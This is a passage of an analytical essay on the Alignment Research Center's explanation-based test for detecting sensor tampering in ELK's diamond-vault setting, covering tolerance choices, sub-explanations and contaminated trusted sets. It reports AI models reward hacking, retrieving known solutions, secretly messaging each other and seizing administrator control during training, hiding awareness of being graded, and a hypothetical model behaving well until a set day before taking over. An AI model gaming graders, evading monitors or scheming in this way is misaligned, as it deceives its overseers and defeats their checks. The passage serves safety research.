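Xu wants the diamond to appear on camera "for the normal reason" but to be in the vault "for any reason," so the history counts only as far back as the diamond being in the vault. An owner doesn't mind if the vault's AI saves the diamond by some unusual means, but does mind if a camera shows a diamond that way.

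### Why a thief may be unable to pass

The Alignment Research Center draws a general claim from the diamond cases. It may be impossible in principle, the post suggests, for a robber to steal the diamond and still have it appear undisturbed on camera for the normal reason. The post does not set the argument out formally, but it seems to run like this:

1. In the trusted cases, the image stays the same because the diamond's atoms remain in place without any large disturbance, light reflects off them, and a working camera records that light.
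2. A new image appears for the normal reason only if all of this also happens in the new case.
3. To steal the diamond, a thief must take those atoms away.
4. After that, an unchanged image must come either from a signal that doesn't depend on the pedestal or from another object in the diamond's place.
5. A signal of that kind means that the camera is no longer recording light from the pedestal. Another object means that there was a large disturbance.

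So a theft that leaves the image unchanged always breaks some part of the normal reason the diamond appears. ARC considers it plausible to *define* an action as "not stealing the diamond" if the diamond still appears for the normal reason afterward.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold. Premise 2 mostly just states what it means for an explanation to capture a case, but premise 3 is open to dispute. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) post, Charlie Steiner describes a heist in which the thief never touches the diamond. The thief makes a copy, then forges evidence that the thief swapped it for the original and that the owner covered up the swap. Once the public believes the story, the thief sells the copy as the real diamond. The diamond in the vault has stayed on camera for the normal reason throughout, so under ARC's definition nobody stole it, although the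 owner has lost much of its value.

Steiner offers this as a plot for a film, and it doesn't do much damage to ARC's purpose. The post is mainly about whether people who appear safe are safe, and it says openly that the meaning of the word "stealing" doesn't matter in the end. But a similar gap exists for people. Someone can look well on camera because they are well, while a clever acquaintance talks them into views they would not endorse on reflection. Christiano and colleagues don't expect ELK to detect this kind of manipulation, and hope to deal with it by other methods.

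### Should a perfect replica count?

An owner who finds an atom-for-atom replica on the pedestal might ask what is missing. The replica is as hard and bright as the original, and no experiment on it could reveal the difference. If the test still rejects it, perhaps the test is tracking something that nobody has reason to care about.

ARC's view on this has changed. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues thought that a model might not have an answer to "Is that really a strawberry?" when an AI had made the thing from scratch, because it is unclear which arrangements of atoms count as strawberries. But they expected clear answers about where it came from. An ordinary strawberry comes from a plant, which grew from a seed, which came from an earlier plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange. Nobody would dispute that this was a strawberry plant. Someone could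 therefore ask for a strawberry with that history without deciding whether the replica is a strawberry.

By the end of 2022, Christiano thought the explanation-based criterion clearly excluded the replica. This seemed like a bug to him at first, but he came to think it was "exactly the right behavior." He compares this to a person asking an AI to move them from one place to another. The AI should not kill them and instantly put a perfect copy at the destination, even if it regards the atoms in a human body as constantly changing and having no fixed identity.

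The criterion can distinguish gradual replacement of a person's atoms from killing and copying them without a theory of personal identity. People's bodies exchange atoms with their surroundings in all the trusted cases, so gradual turnover is part of the normal reason a person looks the same from day to day, while killing and copying is not. The example won't persuade everyone, since some people believe they would survive as an exact copy. It is also less persuasive for strawberries, because someone who eats the replica seems to lose nothing.

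Even so, the test would do much more harm by wrongly accepting replicas than by wrongly rejecting them. An AI might replace people in the first case, but would only pass up some harmless plans in the second. An owner who is content with replicas could presumably include some in the trusted cases, so any good explanation would have to cover them.

Because he changed his mind, Christiano now also wants to find whatever in a model gives rise to the correlations, rather than a particular configuration of atoms that behaves like a strawberry. In one model that might be strawberries as basic objects in the starting state, and in another it might be the shared evolutionary history that makes strawberries resemble one another. A perfect atomic copy of a strawberry would preserve neither the basic object nor the shared history.

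### Kumar's objection

The thief argument is about atoms, light and cameras, but a real normal reason would be about weights and activations. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's post, Ramana Kumar objects that these two kinds of explanation can differ. He contrasts two explanations of why the predictor forecasts a safe diamond in the trusted cases. The first, φ, is that the vault held a diamond, the cameras were working, and the predictor is accurate. The second, π, traces how the predictor's circuits turn these inputs into these images.

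The test checks π rather than φ, which is what the owner cares about. Kumar worries that π could still explain the predictions in new cases where φ is no longer true and some of the diamonds are not safe. The part of π that looks like object permanence might only be a group of circuits that happened to behave that way on the trusted cases. Or the predictor might rely on an alien concept that resembles "diamond" but that people would reject if they understood it. He asked whether ARC was assuming that the predictor contains a recognisable model of the world that people could judge to be good.

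Christiano replied that he was not. He was happy for the predictor's model to be as strange as possible, as long as it produces the appearance of stable diamonds. He also didn't accept φ as an explanation in ARC's sense, because a heuristic argument can't just be an assertion that the predictor works. It has to show which activations are correlated and why that leads to the predictions.

His main answer was that the test considers more than π itself. It checks every sub-explanation of π, meaning every selection of its mechanisms, that still accounts for the predictions in the trusted cases. If any of these fails to cover the new case, the test flags it. Kumar's failure would therefore happen only if all of these sub-explanations, not just some, also covered a theft.

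Christiano could not think of a case like that and tentatively believed that none exists. He asked what would be happening in the vault to make the diamond look undisturbed, and whether people could describe it, as they can describe a swap or a hacked camera, or whether it would be beyond human understanding. He also asked what circuit would naturally handle both this event and the ordinary stability of objects. If the predictor was mistaken, and the real camera would show an empty pedestal, he was much less worried, because developers could train the predictor on the new data.

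These questions have some force, because a predictor that correctly forecasts an unbroken camera image during a theft must compute that image somehow, and the obvious way is to represent the thief's trick. But the reply also leaves it to the critic to produce an example, at a time when ARC could not define an explanation precisely enough for anyone to check one.

Vikrant Varma then suggested two counterexamples. In one, the predictor already reasons deceptively during training, perhaps because it has read ARC's post, so deceptive reasoning becomes part of π. Christiano thought the test could handle this much as it would handle the model that answers honestly only to survive. Since the predictor always decides to tell the truth in the trusted cases, a sub-explanation can replace that decision with a constant and still account for everything the predictor did. It won't account for a later lie,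 so the test will flag it. In the other, the predictor relies on an alien philosophy whose idea of object permanence people would not share, and a robber that is an advanced AI exploits the difference. Christiano again asked what that idea is and how the network implements it, and nobody in the thread answered.

### Whether anything could refute the approach

Kumar also made the sharper complaint that the approach is unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that correctly predicts that the diamond will look safe, knows that it is not safe, and makes that prediction for the usual reason. But if the predictor knows that the diamond is not safe, the usual explanation is ruled out. It seemed to him that ARC had defined "knowing" in terms of explanations and then declared the problem solved. The proposal to define a passing action as "not stealing" is open to a similar complaint.

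Christiano answered that several parts of the plan could plainly fail. There might be no suitable notion of explanation, no way to tell whether an explanation applies to a particular case, or no efficient way to find one. He agreed that the plan also rests on a vaguer philosophical claim, that if every small heuristic argument that explains the predictor's behaviour in the trusted cases also applies to the new case, then the predictor doesn't know that anything odd is going on.

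He argued that the claim could be challenged with examples. Critics could look for a predictor that intuitively knows the difference between two mechanisms even though no heuristic argument separates them. They could also drop the word "know" and look for a plausible way for training to produce a model that carries out a complicated plan to tamper with the sensors, again with no argument to separate this from the normal reason. If ARC ever had a working method, researchers could test whether it caught known backdoors or known sensor tampering in trained models. He thought the difficulty was that nobody could judge the last step of the plan before knowing how the first had turned out.

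This seems a fair answer to the charge of unfalsifiability, but it narrows what the test guarantees. Suppose a predictor forecasts no change on the pedestal unless it represents someone coming through the door. A thief comes up through the floor, which the predictor doesn't represent, and swaps the diamond for a flawless fake. The predictor forecasts a diamond on camera in the usual way, and the camera shows one. Kumar's objection describes this case accurately, since the normal reason applies even though the diamond is gone. On Christiano's account, the test has not failed, because the predictor had no knowledge of the theft to elicit. A planner relying on this predictor could neither deliberately seek out such a swap nor guard against one.

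## When tampering is a rare part of the normal explanation

The argument that a thief can't pass the test assumed that the normal reason involves only the diamond's atoms staying put and a working camera recording the light they reflect. A real explanation of a predictor's output would almost certainly include some tampering as well, even if nobody had tampered with anything in the trusted cases. A tampered image could then count as appearing for the normal reason. The test needs a way to disregard the tampering part of the explanation, although nobody can identify and delete it.

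### Where tampering can get in

One place tampering can appear is the predictor's training data. Tampering there does no harm by itself and may even be unavoidable. The predictor has to forecast the results of very sophisticated plans, and Christiano and colleagues expect that developers may need to train it on increasingly sophisticated plans, not just those of a weak AI. Some of those plans may well hack the camera. But the test only requires explaining the predictor's output on the reference distribution, which can be a much smaller, carefully chosen set of cases.

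The reference set can also include cases of tampering, when people vouch for a diamond that a thief has already replaced. They may not know how often this has happened.

Even when the reference set contains no tampering, the predictor still assigns some probability to it. For an evening when nobody ends up coming near the vault, the predictor might have given a 99% chance that the diamond would stay and appear on camera, and a 0.1% chance that someone would steal it and play a recording. Its forecast of a diamond on screen would then be 99.1%. The explanation has to account for this forecast, even though no theft followed, and 1/991 of the forecast probability comes from the predictor's model of tampering. An explanation that left out tampering would give 99%, which is slightly too low. So the best explanation, as the Alignment Research Center puts it in its 2022 post, "would include sensor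 tampering alongside other mechanisms."

Checking the videos more carefully won't remove the part of the explanation that involves tampering. In the Game of Life model, the starting grid is random, so any finite arrangement of cells has some chance of turning up, including a machine that would convince the scientists that a glider has gone past. Christiano notes that such machines are possible, at least if the sensors are built out of cells, and that they explain a vanishingly small part of the correlation between A and B.

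The test depends on tampering's share of the regularity, which can be much larger than the frequency of tampering. Christiano and colleagues describe a robber who will take the diamond unless the vault stops the theft. The vault has a 1% chance of stopping it and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore appears safe 2% of the time, and tampering accounts for half of those cases.

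The share also depends on the probabilities the predictor assigns, which people may not know. In the same example, some plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory, which can corrupt nearby locations and eventually the camera. People can see that a plan does this but not why it matters, so they still put the chance of tampering at 1%. The predictor models the mechanism and assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 50% chance to the diamond looking safe, so tampering makes up 98% of the probability that the diamond looks safe.

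### Dropping the bad reasons without identifying them

A messy network probably has many reasons for predicting a stable diamond. The Alignment Research Center imagines a thousand different heuristics that each explain why images don't change over time. None of them comes with a label saying whether it involves a real diamond. To see how a test could work anyway, the post starts with a simplified setting in which the reasons are disjoint, meaning that each safe-looking diamond comes about through exactly one of them. If reason k produces the regularity with probability pₖ on the reference distribution, its share is

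qₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)

The procedure then goes as follows:

1. Find the explanation π of why the predictor often forecasts a safe-looking diamond in the trusted cases.
2. Choose a tolerance, ε, that is larger than the total share of all the bad reasons, such as hacked cameras and fake diamonds.
3. Form sub-explanations by keeping some of the mechanisms in π and ignoring the rest. Call a sub-explanation plausibly good if it still explains at least 1 − ε of the regularity in the trusted cases.
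4. When the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond in a new case, work out how much of that forecast each plausibly good sub-explanation explains, and take the lowest figure as the score.
5. Treat a low score as a sign that the diamond may appear safe for an abnormal reason.

The only judgment about tampering that people have to make is in step 2, where they judge that the bad reasons together have a share below ε. They don't need to know which reasons are bad. If their judgment is right, the sub-explanation containing all the good reasons and nothing else explains at least 1 − ε of the regularity, so it is one of the plausibly good ones. It explains none of a forecast that comes about entirely through tampering, so the lowest score for that forecast is zero.

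With disjoint reasons, we can work out exactly which cases the test flags. Suppose a new case comes about through reason j. A sub-explanation explains all of the case if it includes j and none of it otherwise, so the score is zero exactly when some plausibly good sub-explanation leaves j out. The one most likely to qualify drops j and keeps everything else, which explains 1 − qⱼ of the regularity. It is plausibly good if 1 − qⱼ ≥ 1 − ε, which is the same as qⱼ ≤ ε. If qⱼ is larger than ε, nothing that leaves out j explains enough, so every plausibly good sub-explanation includes it and the score is 1. In short:

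the test flags a case that comes about through reason j if and only if qⱼ ≤ ε

Once the explanation has sorted cases by mechanism, the test's verdict on a case depends only on how common its mechanism was. The test uses no information about whether that mechanism keeps the diamond in the vault.

Real explanations don't divide this neatly, and a new forecast may come partly from one reason and partly from another. The score can then fall between 0 and 1, which is useful to a planner. Suppose one plan has a 70% chance of stopping a thief and a 20% chance of fooling the camera, while a second has an 80% chance of stopping the thief and no chance of fooling the camera. A planner that looks only at the predicted video prefers the first plan, because the diamond appears safe with a probability of 90%. If a plausibly good sub-explanation can leave out tampering, it explains only 70 of those 90 percentage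 points, but all 80 for the second plan. A planner that maximises the part explained therefore picks the second plan.

Someone still has to search for the sub-explanation with the lowest score. N reasons can be combined into 2ᴺ sub-explanations, but if the reasons are disjoint, it is enough to try dropping each one in turn. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's post, Charlie Steiner worried that the search would require a second AI, which might itself need watching. Christiano answered that finding an explanation and finding a suitable sub-explanation are both problems in NP, which means a computer can quickly check a proposed solution and nobody has to trust whatever proposed it.

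This reassurance applies only when a forecast is flagged. A sub-explanation that explains 1 − ε of the trusted behaviour but not the new forecast is enough to flag it, and anyone can check that sub-explanation. A pass means that no such sub-explanation exists. Failing to find one doesn't prove this, so a weak search would miss tampering.

### What different tolerances catch

For example, suppose that in 90% of the trusted cases where the diamond looks safe, nobody disturbs it, and in 9.6% the vault's defences stop a thief. In another 0.3%, the diamond is really safe for a rarer reason, perhaps because a clamp holds it in place during an earthquake. In the last 0.1%, tampering makes the diamond look safe.

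If ε is 0.2%, a sub-explanation has to explain at least 99.8% of the regularity. Dropping tampering leaves 99.9%, so the test flags tampering. Dropping the earthquake leaves only 99.7%, so the earthquake passes, and this tolerance sorts all four reasons correctly. Someone less sure of the trusted cases might choose an ε of 0.5% to be safe. Dropping both tampering and the earthquake still leaves 99.6%, so a sub-explanation can then drop either or both, and the test flags the earthquake too. This mistake seems minor, because it affects three ordinary cases in a thousand and the guarded diamond still passes.

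If tampering rises to 2% and the undisturbed share falls to 88.1%, tampering passes with either of these tolerances, because dropping it leaves only 98%. It gets a score of 1, the same as an undisturbed diamond, so the owner has no warning that ε was too small. With an ε of 0.5%, the test accepts the hacked camera but rejects the diamond that survived the earthquake. Any ε of at least 2% would catch the tampering. It would also flag the earthquake, but the guarded diamond would still pass if ε were below 9.6%.

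At 10% tampering, no choice of ε works well. Suppose the other shares are 82% undisturbed, 7.7% guarded and 0.3% rare but honest. An ε that catches tampering must be at least 10%, which is more than the guarded share. So the test either accepts hacked cameras or rejects every case in which the vault's defences stopped a thief, leaving the owner with a vault that could keep the diamond only when nobody tried to steal it.

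| Tampering share | ε | Tampering | Rare but honest | Guarded | Undisturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | Flagged | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | Flagged | Flagged | Passes | Passes |
| 2% | 0.5% | Passes | Flagged | Passes | Passes |
| 2% | 2% | Flagged | Flagged | Passes | Passes |
| 10% | 0.5% | Passes | Flagged | Passes | Passes |
| 10% | 10% | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Passes |

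Any tolerance ε that catches tampering with share q also flags every honest reason whose share is q or less. Adjusting ε therefore can't help when tampering is more common than the honest reason the owner wants to keep.

Adjusting the reference set can sometimes solve this problem. If people understand earthquakes well enough to stage them safely, they can add more earthquake cases to the set. If earthquakes account for 300 of 100,000 cases where the diamond looks safe, adding about 200 more would raise their share above 0.5%, and the test would then pass them at the larger tolerance. This doesn't work for honest outcomes that people can't yet produce or recognise, which need a refinement that uses two sensors.

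### Acorns and the simplest explanation

A bad reason's share of the explanation also depends on which regularity people choose to explain. In the Game of Life example, explaining the correlation between the sensors removes coincidence from the list of reasons, but not acorns. Christiano imagines an acorn appearing between the sensors, expanding without meeting debris and setting off both. He isn't sure this can happen and uses the acorn as a stand-in for any rare cause.

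Christiano supposes that gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation and acorns for the remaining 0.01%. If the scientists require an argument to explain at least 99.9% of the correlation, so that ε is 0.1%, an argument that leaves out acorns is still good enough. The test therefore always flags an acorn as possibly not a glider.

The owner of the vault could presumably benefit in the same way from explaining a more demanding pattern, such as six cameras and a scale agreeing for a week. A hack that fools one camera helps explain why that camera shows a diamond, but not why all the instruments agree, so tampering should explain a smaller share of the agreement.

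The scientists could also look for the simplest argument that reaches the 99.9% threshold and ask whether that argument covers the new case. The simplest argument might well leave out acorns, since mentioning them makes an argument longer and isn't necessary to reach 99.9%. This was ARC's original hope. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues considered training a reporter together with a reason why its answers fit what people know about the world, and preferring simpler reasons.

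People know that a diamond in the room after 10 minutes will probably still be there after 11. A reporter's answers might be consistent with this for a simple reason, such as a large weight between two neurons that represent the diamond's presence at the two times. Christiano and colleagues hoped that a direct translator, which reads its answers off the predictor's own model, would be consistent because of simple local facts like this. A human simulator's consistency would have a less direct explanation, which would first use facts about the predictor to explain the patterns in the video, and then use those patterns to explain why the answers fit together.

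Christiano later judged that preferring simple arguments works better than other ways of steering training toward an honest reporter, but not always. For example, an argument can be short because it is vague, and "the picture usually stays as it was a moment ago" covers both an untouched diamond and a recording of one. If that were the simplest argument, the recording would pass as a real diamond.

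The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore switched to checking whether *any* good enough argument leaves out the new case. The vague argument is then no longer a problem, because a longer one about atoms and light also explains the trusted cases and doesn't cover the recording. In the comments on ARC's post, Christiano describes the change as giving up on the "easy outs." The earlier methods depended on the honest reporter happening to be simpler or faster, while the new one is an attempt to define what it means for something to happen for the typical reason.

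### A billion kinds of object permanence

Searching for any argument that leaves out a case makes false alarms more likely. The Alignment Research Center gives an example in which ε is one billionth and the diamond's stable appearance has a billion equally important causes, perhaps a billion types of object permanence. In a new case, the diamond appears safe because of type 79,927,168. That type accounts for exactly ε of the stable appearance, so a plausibly good sub-explanation can omit it, and the test can't distinguish it from tampering.

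If the causes are disjoint, the same is true of all the other types, so the test would flag every trusted case. ARC nevertheless calls these errors mild and manageable, and suggests two ways to avoid them. One is to make ε smaller. With ε at half a billionth, no sub-explanation can omit even one type, so every trusted case passes. But people would then have to guarantee that tampering accounts for less than one safe-looking diamond in two billion, which seems a lot to ask.

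The other approach is to have the AI produce a range of plans whose reasons for success occur about as often as they do in the trusted cases. Suppose the AI spreads its plans evenly over all billion types, and the owner scores the whole collection at once. A plausibly good sub-explanation leaves out at most a billionth of the trusted behaviour, so it also leaves out at most a billionth of the collection, and the collection scores almost 1. If one plan in a hundred relied on tampering, a sub-explanation without tampering would explain no more than 99% of the collection, and the owner would notice the gap. The drawback is that the AI can't always choose its best plan. Even if type 79,927,168 gives the best protection, the AI can use it for only one plan in a billion.

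The example also depends on what counts as a single reason. Any one kind of double crash that a glider survives by luck will almost never be common enough to count as normal. But Christiano allows that there might be a systematic reason why gliders tend to survive many kinds of crash without changing their travel time. An argument based on that reason would cover all those crashes, and their combined share might exceed ε.

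### Splitting an argument by an irrelevant event

Someone can also deliberately split one common reason into rare pieces, which makes the test fail completely. Christiano takes the argument that gliders sometimes appear and travel from A to B, and splits it by an arbitrary event X. One part covers the cases where X happens and a glider travels from A to B, and the other covers the cases where a glider does so without X. Each part is a valid argument for its own cases, even if X has nothing to do with gliders.

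Suppose a new run has an ordinary glider and many cells far from its path that start alive. Each cell had a 10% chance of starting alive, so the chance that any four particular cells all do is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. Let X be the event that four particular cells, chosen from the distant ones that started alive in this run, all start alive. The part of the argument that assumes X is false still explains 99.99% of the correlation, more than the required 99.9%, but it doesn't cover this run, so the test flags an ordinary glider because of four cells that had no effect on it.

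The same trick works on any run, since the starting grid always has enough live cells to choose from. It also works in the vault. If trusted videos start at random times of day, only one in 86,400 starts at 3:17:43 p.m. An argument about diamonds in videos that start at any other time explains nearly all the trusted videos, but not those that start at that second.

Choosing a smaller ε doesn't help, because X can always include more cells. The Alignment Research Center warns that choosing a sub-explanation must be like picking terms from a sum, not like training a classifier that is free to cherry-pick which cases to call good. With that freedom, one can always leave out exactly the case in question.

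Looking for the simplest argument would probably rule out these splits, because listing irrelevant cells makes an argument longer. But ARC was no longer pursuing that method, and Christiano suggests two structural fixes instead.

One option is to say that an argument captures every case in which the steps it actually uses occur. The argument that covers only runs without X never uses the absence of X to show that the glider reaches B. Its steps about the glider and its empty path also work in a run where X happens, so it would capture that run too. Assumptions that an argument does use would still limit what it captures. For example, an argument that relies on the glider's path being empty wouldn't capture a run with debris in the way.

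The other fix is to consider only sub-explanations that are subsets of a single argument, π, rather than every argument that explains the trusted cases. If the four distant cells don't appear in π, then an argument that first divides runs by the state of those cells is hopefully not a subset of π. The five-step procedure uses this version. In his discussion with Ramana Kumar on the Alignment Research Center's post, Christiano left open checking all explanations, if that could be done without false alarms.

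Neither fix is a definition yet. The first needs a formal way to tell which assumptions an argument uses, and the second needs a formal way to tell what counts as a subset of an argument. A later paper, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), contains an example where subsets are easy to define. It considers the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without any information about these digits, an estimator treats each as 4.5 on average and estimates the sum as 90. Given a proof that the digit for √101 is 5, it should change only that term, which makes the estimate 90.5. With all twenty proofs, it reaches the true value, 78. Each argument concerns one term, so it is clear what remains when someone drops an argument.

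The paper also mentions "independence of irrelevant arguments" as a property that earlier work had wanted estimators to have, without stating it formally. Presumably a proof about √200, which isn't in the sum, should not change the estimate. Even a precise version of this property might not prevent the split by X, because the two halves of the glider argument add up to the same estimate as the whole. The problem appears only when someone drops one half and asks whether the other half captures a particular run.

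The test's result therefore depends heavily on how finely π is divided. If π has too many separable parts, the test can flag anything, and Christiano told Kumar that limiting the number of sub-explanations was one of the steps that could fail. With too few parts, a single step in π may cover both an undisturbed diamond and a looped recording, so that no sub-explanation can drop the recording without also dropping the diamond. With the original invented shares, that step would account for 90.1% of the regularity, and the recording would pass at any reasonable tolerance.

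## When tampering was common or unnoticed in the trusted cases

To choose a tolerance, someone has to set an upper limit on how much of the regularity comes from tampering. The reviewers' record of which videos they approved and rejected gives little help, because any successful fake would be among the approved videos.

Suppose reviewers watch 100,000 videos in which the diamond looks safe, spot tampering in 100 of them, and discard those. If they catch 99% of all tampering, about one tampered video remains. If they catch only 5%, 1,900 remain, or about 1.9% of the set. The reviewers' record is the same in both cases, but with a tolerance of 0.5%, the test would flag a hacked camera only in the first.

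The owner could estimate the reviewers' catch rate by hiding known fakes among the videos and counting how many the reviewers find. But this measures how well they catch tricks people can devise, and a capable AI system may find others. A second team of reviewers helps only if it makes different mistakes, and a perfect forgery would fool both teams.

In his interview with Filan, Mark Xu himself asks, "How do you know that your clean set is clean?" and admits that he doesn't quite know. He does argue that, given a clean set, misbehaviour must be rare. If an AI system has behaved well in a million cases, it can't be misbehaving at a rate much above one in a million, or people would have seen it. The last step is weak here because it applies only to misbehaviour that people would have noticed.

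### Cheating in real training runs

AI companies face a version of this problem when they train a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. A grader, often a program, takes the place of the camera. A model can score well by doing the task or by finding a way around it, which researchers call reward hacking.

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, audited the 147 task environments on which they trained a model. They had checked the environments before training and reviewed the model's behaviour every one to three days during it. Even so, 60 environments revealed some form of the reference answer. In one task, the model had to build a program that runs WebAssembly code, and 53 of 225 attempts got exactly the score that a program gets by printing "error" every time, which was 75% of the best honest score. Another task asked for a database server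 written in Rust, and one submission used a Rust program to start a server written in Python. A sandbox should have prevented this, but it had never switched on.

Fixing one weakness often shifted the cheating to another. Some coding tasks had left the correct solution in the project's version history. After Zarov and colleagues removed it, one audit found that the model had downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 attempts. Those attempts averaged a score of 0.58, against 0.05 for the others. They made up 36% of the attempts but earned about 87% of the total score. Choosing trusted cases by high score would therefore have selected mostly attempts that involved downloading.

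Cheating can also go unnoticed for a long time. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months during training. They first used it to pass messages to each other and later gained administrator control. OpenAI found out only when the system crashed in early July 2026. It fixed the weaknesses and continued training, but within days the models had found a new way to communicate through the same system. A trusted set drawn from those runs in June would have contained behaviour that nobody at the company knew about, although passing messages is not the same as faking a score.

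Models also cheat on tests after training. Rogero cites an analysis by Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a programming benchmark. An auditing model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. If someone used these successes as trusted cases, and treated retrieval and honest work as one reason each, a tolerance between 37% and 63% would make the test flag honest work, the rarer reason, and pass the retrieved solutions. No tolerance would make it flag retrieval and pass honest work.

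The share of tampered cases measured at one stage of training may be badly out of date at the next. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers fine-tuned several models on about 15,600 examples, of which 1.2% showed reward hacking. The models started reinforcement learning with almost no hacking, but most learned to hack within 100 training steps. Two ended with hacking rates above 96%, while one, Llama 3.1 8B, stayed near zero.

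These examples make it hard to assume that well under 1% of a predictor's trusted cases contain tampering just because developers have checked their data and the scores look good. They don't establish the actual share, because they come from settings where researchers were looking for cheating and where an answer key or a downloaded file leaves traces.

### Clean or diverse

Reviewers could restrict the trusted cases to situations they understand very well. But the test flags anything that works differently from the trusted cases, so those cases also have to cover the kinds of situation the AI system will meet later. A researcher who worked at ARC until January 2025 has argued that a set diverse enough to be useful probably already includes some misbehaviour by the AI.

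In Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking in production training, as Rogero summarises it, a model that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A trusted set made up of casual chats would have shown no misbehaviour, but it would have left out the complex tasks. Adding them would have made the set more diverse but also brought in the misbehaviour.

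ARC can answer that the trusted set doesn't need to be perfectly clean, as long as tampering is rarer in it than every honest reason the owner wants to keep. But diversity also makes this condition harder to meet. If the set is spread evenly over 1,000 honest ways for the diamond to stay safe, each has a share of about 0.1%, and any kind of tampering must be rarer than that. With 10,000 honest ways, the limit is about 0.01%. Reviewers would have to guarantee a lower rate of tampering while judging less familiar situations, where they are presumably worse at spotting it.

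The dilemma is likely but not certain to arise, because a model might cheat in only a few kinds of task, and developers could then leave those out and lose little. The Avalon-M1 audit suggests that they would lose much more in practice. Leaving out every environment that leaked an answer would have removed about 40% of the environments, and Zarov and colleagues made fixes of some kind in 114 environment repositories.

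### When deception is the usual reason

Some models might behave well throughout the trusted cases for a bad reason. In the interview with Xu, Filan imagines an AI that makes the same plan every day, which is to play nice until day 50 and then take over. Suppose training covers only the first 40 days. On day 50, the AI acts on the plan it has had all along, so it isn't obvious that anything about its reasoning has changed.

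Xu replies that an explanation of the AI's good behaviour has to mention the date. The AI behaves well in training because it checks whether day 50 has arrived and finds that it has not. On day 50, that step in the explanation no longer holds, so the test flags the case. This is a concrete example of the Alignment Research Center's distinction between a fixed decision to be honest in the trusted cases and a later change of strategy.

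The former ARC researcher doubts that this distinction will hold up. He argues that a scheming model always takes whatever action is most useful at that moment for gaining power, so it betrays later for the same reason it behaved well in training. The model may also have committed small, unnoticed acts of subversion in training, in which case the betrayal isn't entirely new.

Christiano's argument works only if the decision whether to be honest has the same outcome in nearly all the trusted cases. π must also represent that decision as a separate step, so that a sub-explanation can hold it fixed while keeping the rest of the model's reasoning. The objection succeeds if either condition fails.

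Suppose a model calculates, in each of a million trusted cases, whether it could get away with a lie. If the answer is always no, a sub-explanation can replace the calculation with a constant "no", and the test flags a later lie, as in Christiano's reply to Varma. If the answer was instead yes in 2% of the trusted cases, and the model lied unnoticed in those, the constant explains only 98% of the behaviour, which isn't enough at a tolerance of 0.5%. Every plausibly good sub-explanation then has to keep some of the calculation that leads to lying, so it may also cover the later lie. A major betrayal might still stand out because it uses steps that small lies don't, such as a plan to disable every camera. The dispute therefore depends partly on how finely π divides, and partly on the same unknown share of tampering.

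Some evidence shows that a model's honesty can depend on what it believes about its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that graders reward one style of code while another authority, such as the developer, prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed the two claims. They then measured how much more often each copy followed the grader's supposed preference, a difference they call the grader gap.

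Over a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, the grader gap tended to grow, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. In tasks that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor, a late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed that graders reward honesty. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model like this can look identical to a well-intentioned one while a grader is watching.

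If, in every trusted case, such a model believed that graders reward honesty, Christiano's argument would apply to that belief, and the test would flag a lie caused by a change in it. The experiment gives this some support, since changing the model's beliefs was enough to change its behavior. But the researchers changed the belief through further training, whereas the test would have to find the belief inside the network.

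The belief may also change during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports significant rates of reasoning about being graded, which the model doesn't always put into words. Digital Applied (2026) gives figures from the card for coding environments with an unusually high risk of grader hacking. About 24% of training episodes there involved hidden awareness of being graded, and 6% were actively exploitative. If that awareness affected the results, every sub-explanation at a small tolerance would have to include it. The figures don't apply to training as a whole.

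### Good behaviour as a brute fact

The test could also miss contamination because of what the explanation assumes. Any explanation of a trained network has to assume some facts about the outside world. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words often appear together in its training text, and nothing inside the network explains why they do. An explanation might similarly assume that "the model behaves well when people ask it to". It would then account for every trusted case without showing why the model behaves well, and a scheming model would have the same normal reason as an honest one.

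The former ARC researcher considered this the point where the project was most likely to fail. He saw no clear line between a harmless fact about word order and a fact complicated enough to hide deception. At the time, ARC expected to accept even some facts about a network's calculations, such as a chess program's rule that a queen is worth nine pawns. If ARC could accept that rule without explaining where it came from, it was hard to see why it couldn't also accept "the model tells the truth."

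Christiano gave a new answer in 2026. ARC now intends to explain everything a network computes, and to take facts as given only when they concern outside data. For a chess program, ARC should be able to work out from the network how much less often the program wins after losing its queen, and do so more accurately than by playing out a set of games. ARC therefore no longer takes the queen's value or the model's honesty as given.

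Christiano expects the method to use the simplest facts about the data that suffice. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny number of the model's parameters. The claim that a particular model M always behaves well is about as complicated as M itself. It could be true of the data if someone drew cases at random and discarded every case in which M misbehaved. But Christiano argues that no machine learning system would adopt such a complicated hypothesis when simpler ones were available.

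People who clean a reference set do something similar when they discard the cases in which they catch the model misbehaving. Discarding a few should make little difference, but if they discard many, an explanation built from simple facts would presumably predict more misbehaviour than the cleaned set contains. The owner could take that mismatch as a sign that the approved cases make the model look better than it is.

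Christiano gives a persuasive reason why an explanation shouldn't simply assume good behaviour, but his answer doesn't remove tampering that is already in the trusted cases, because a complete explanation would have to include it. His answer is also untested. He thinks ARC could test it fairly quickly, but only after learning to explain networks in purely computational settings, which ARC can't yet do.

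### Checking fewer cases more carefully

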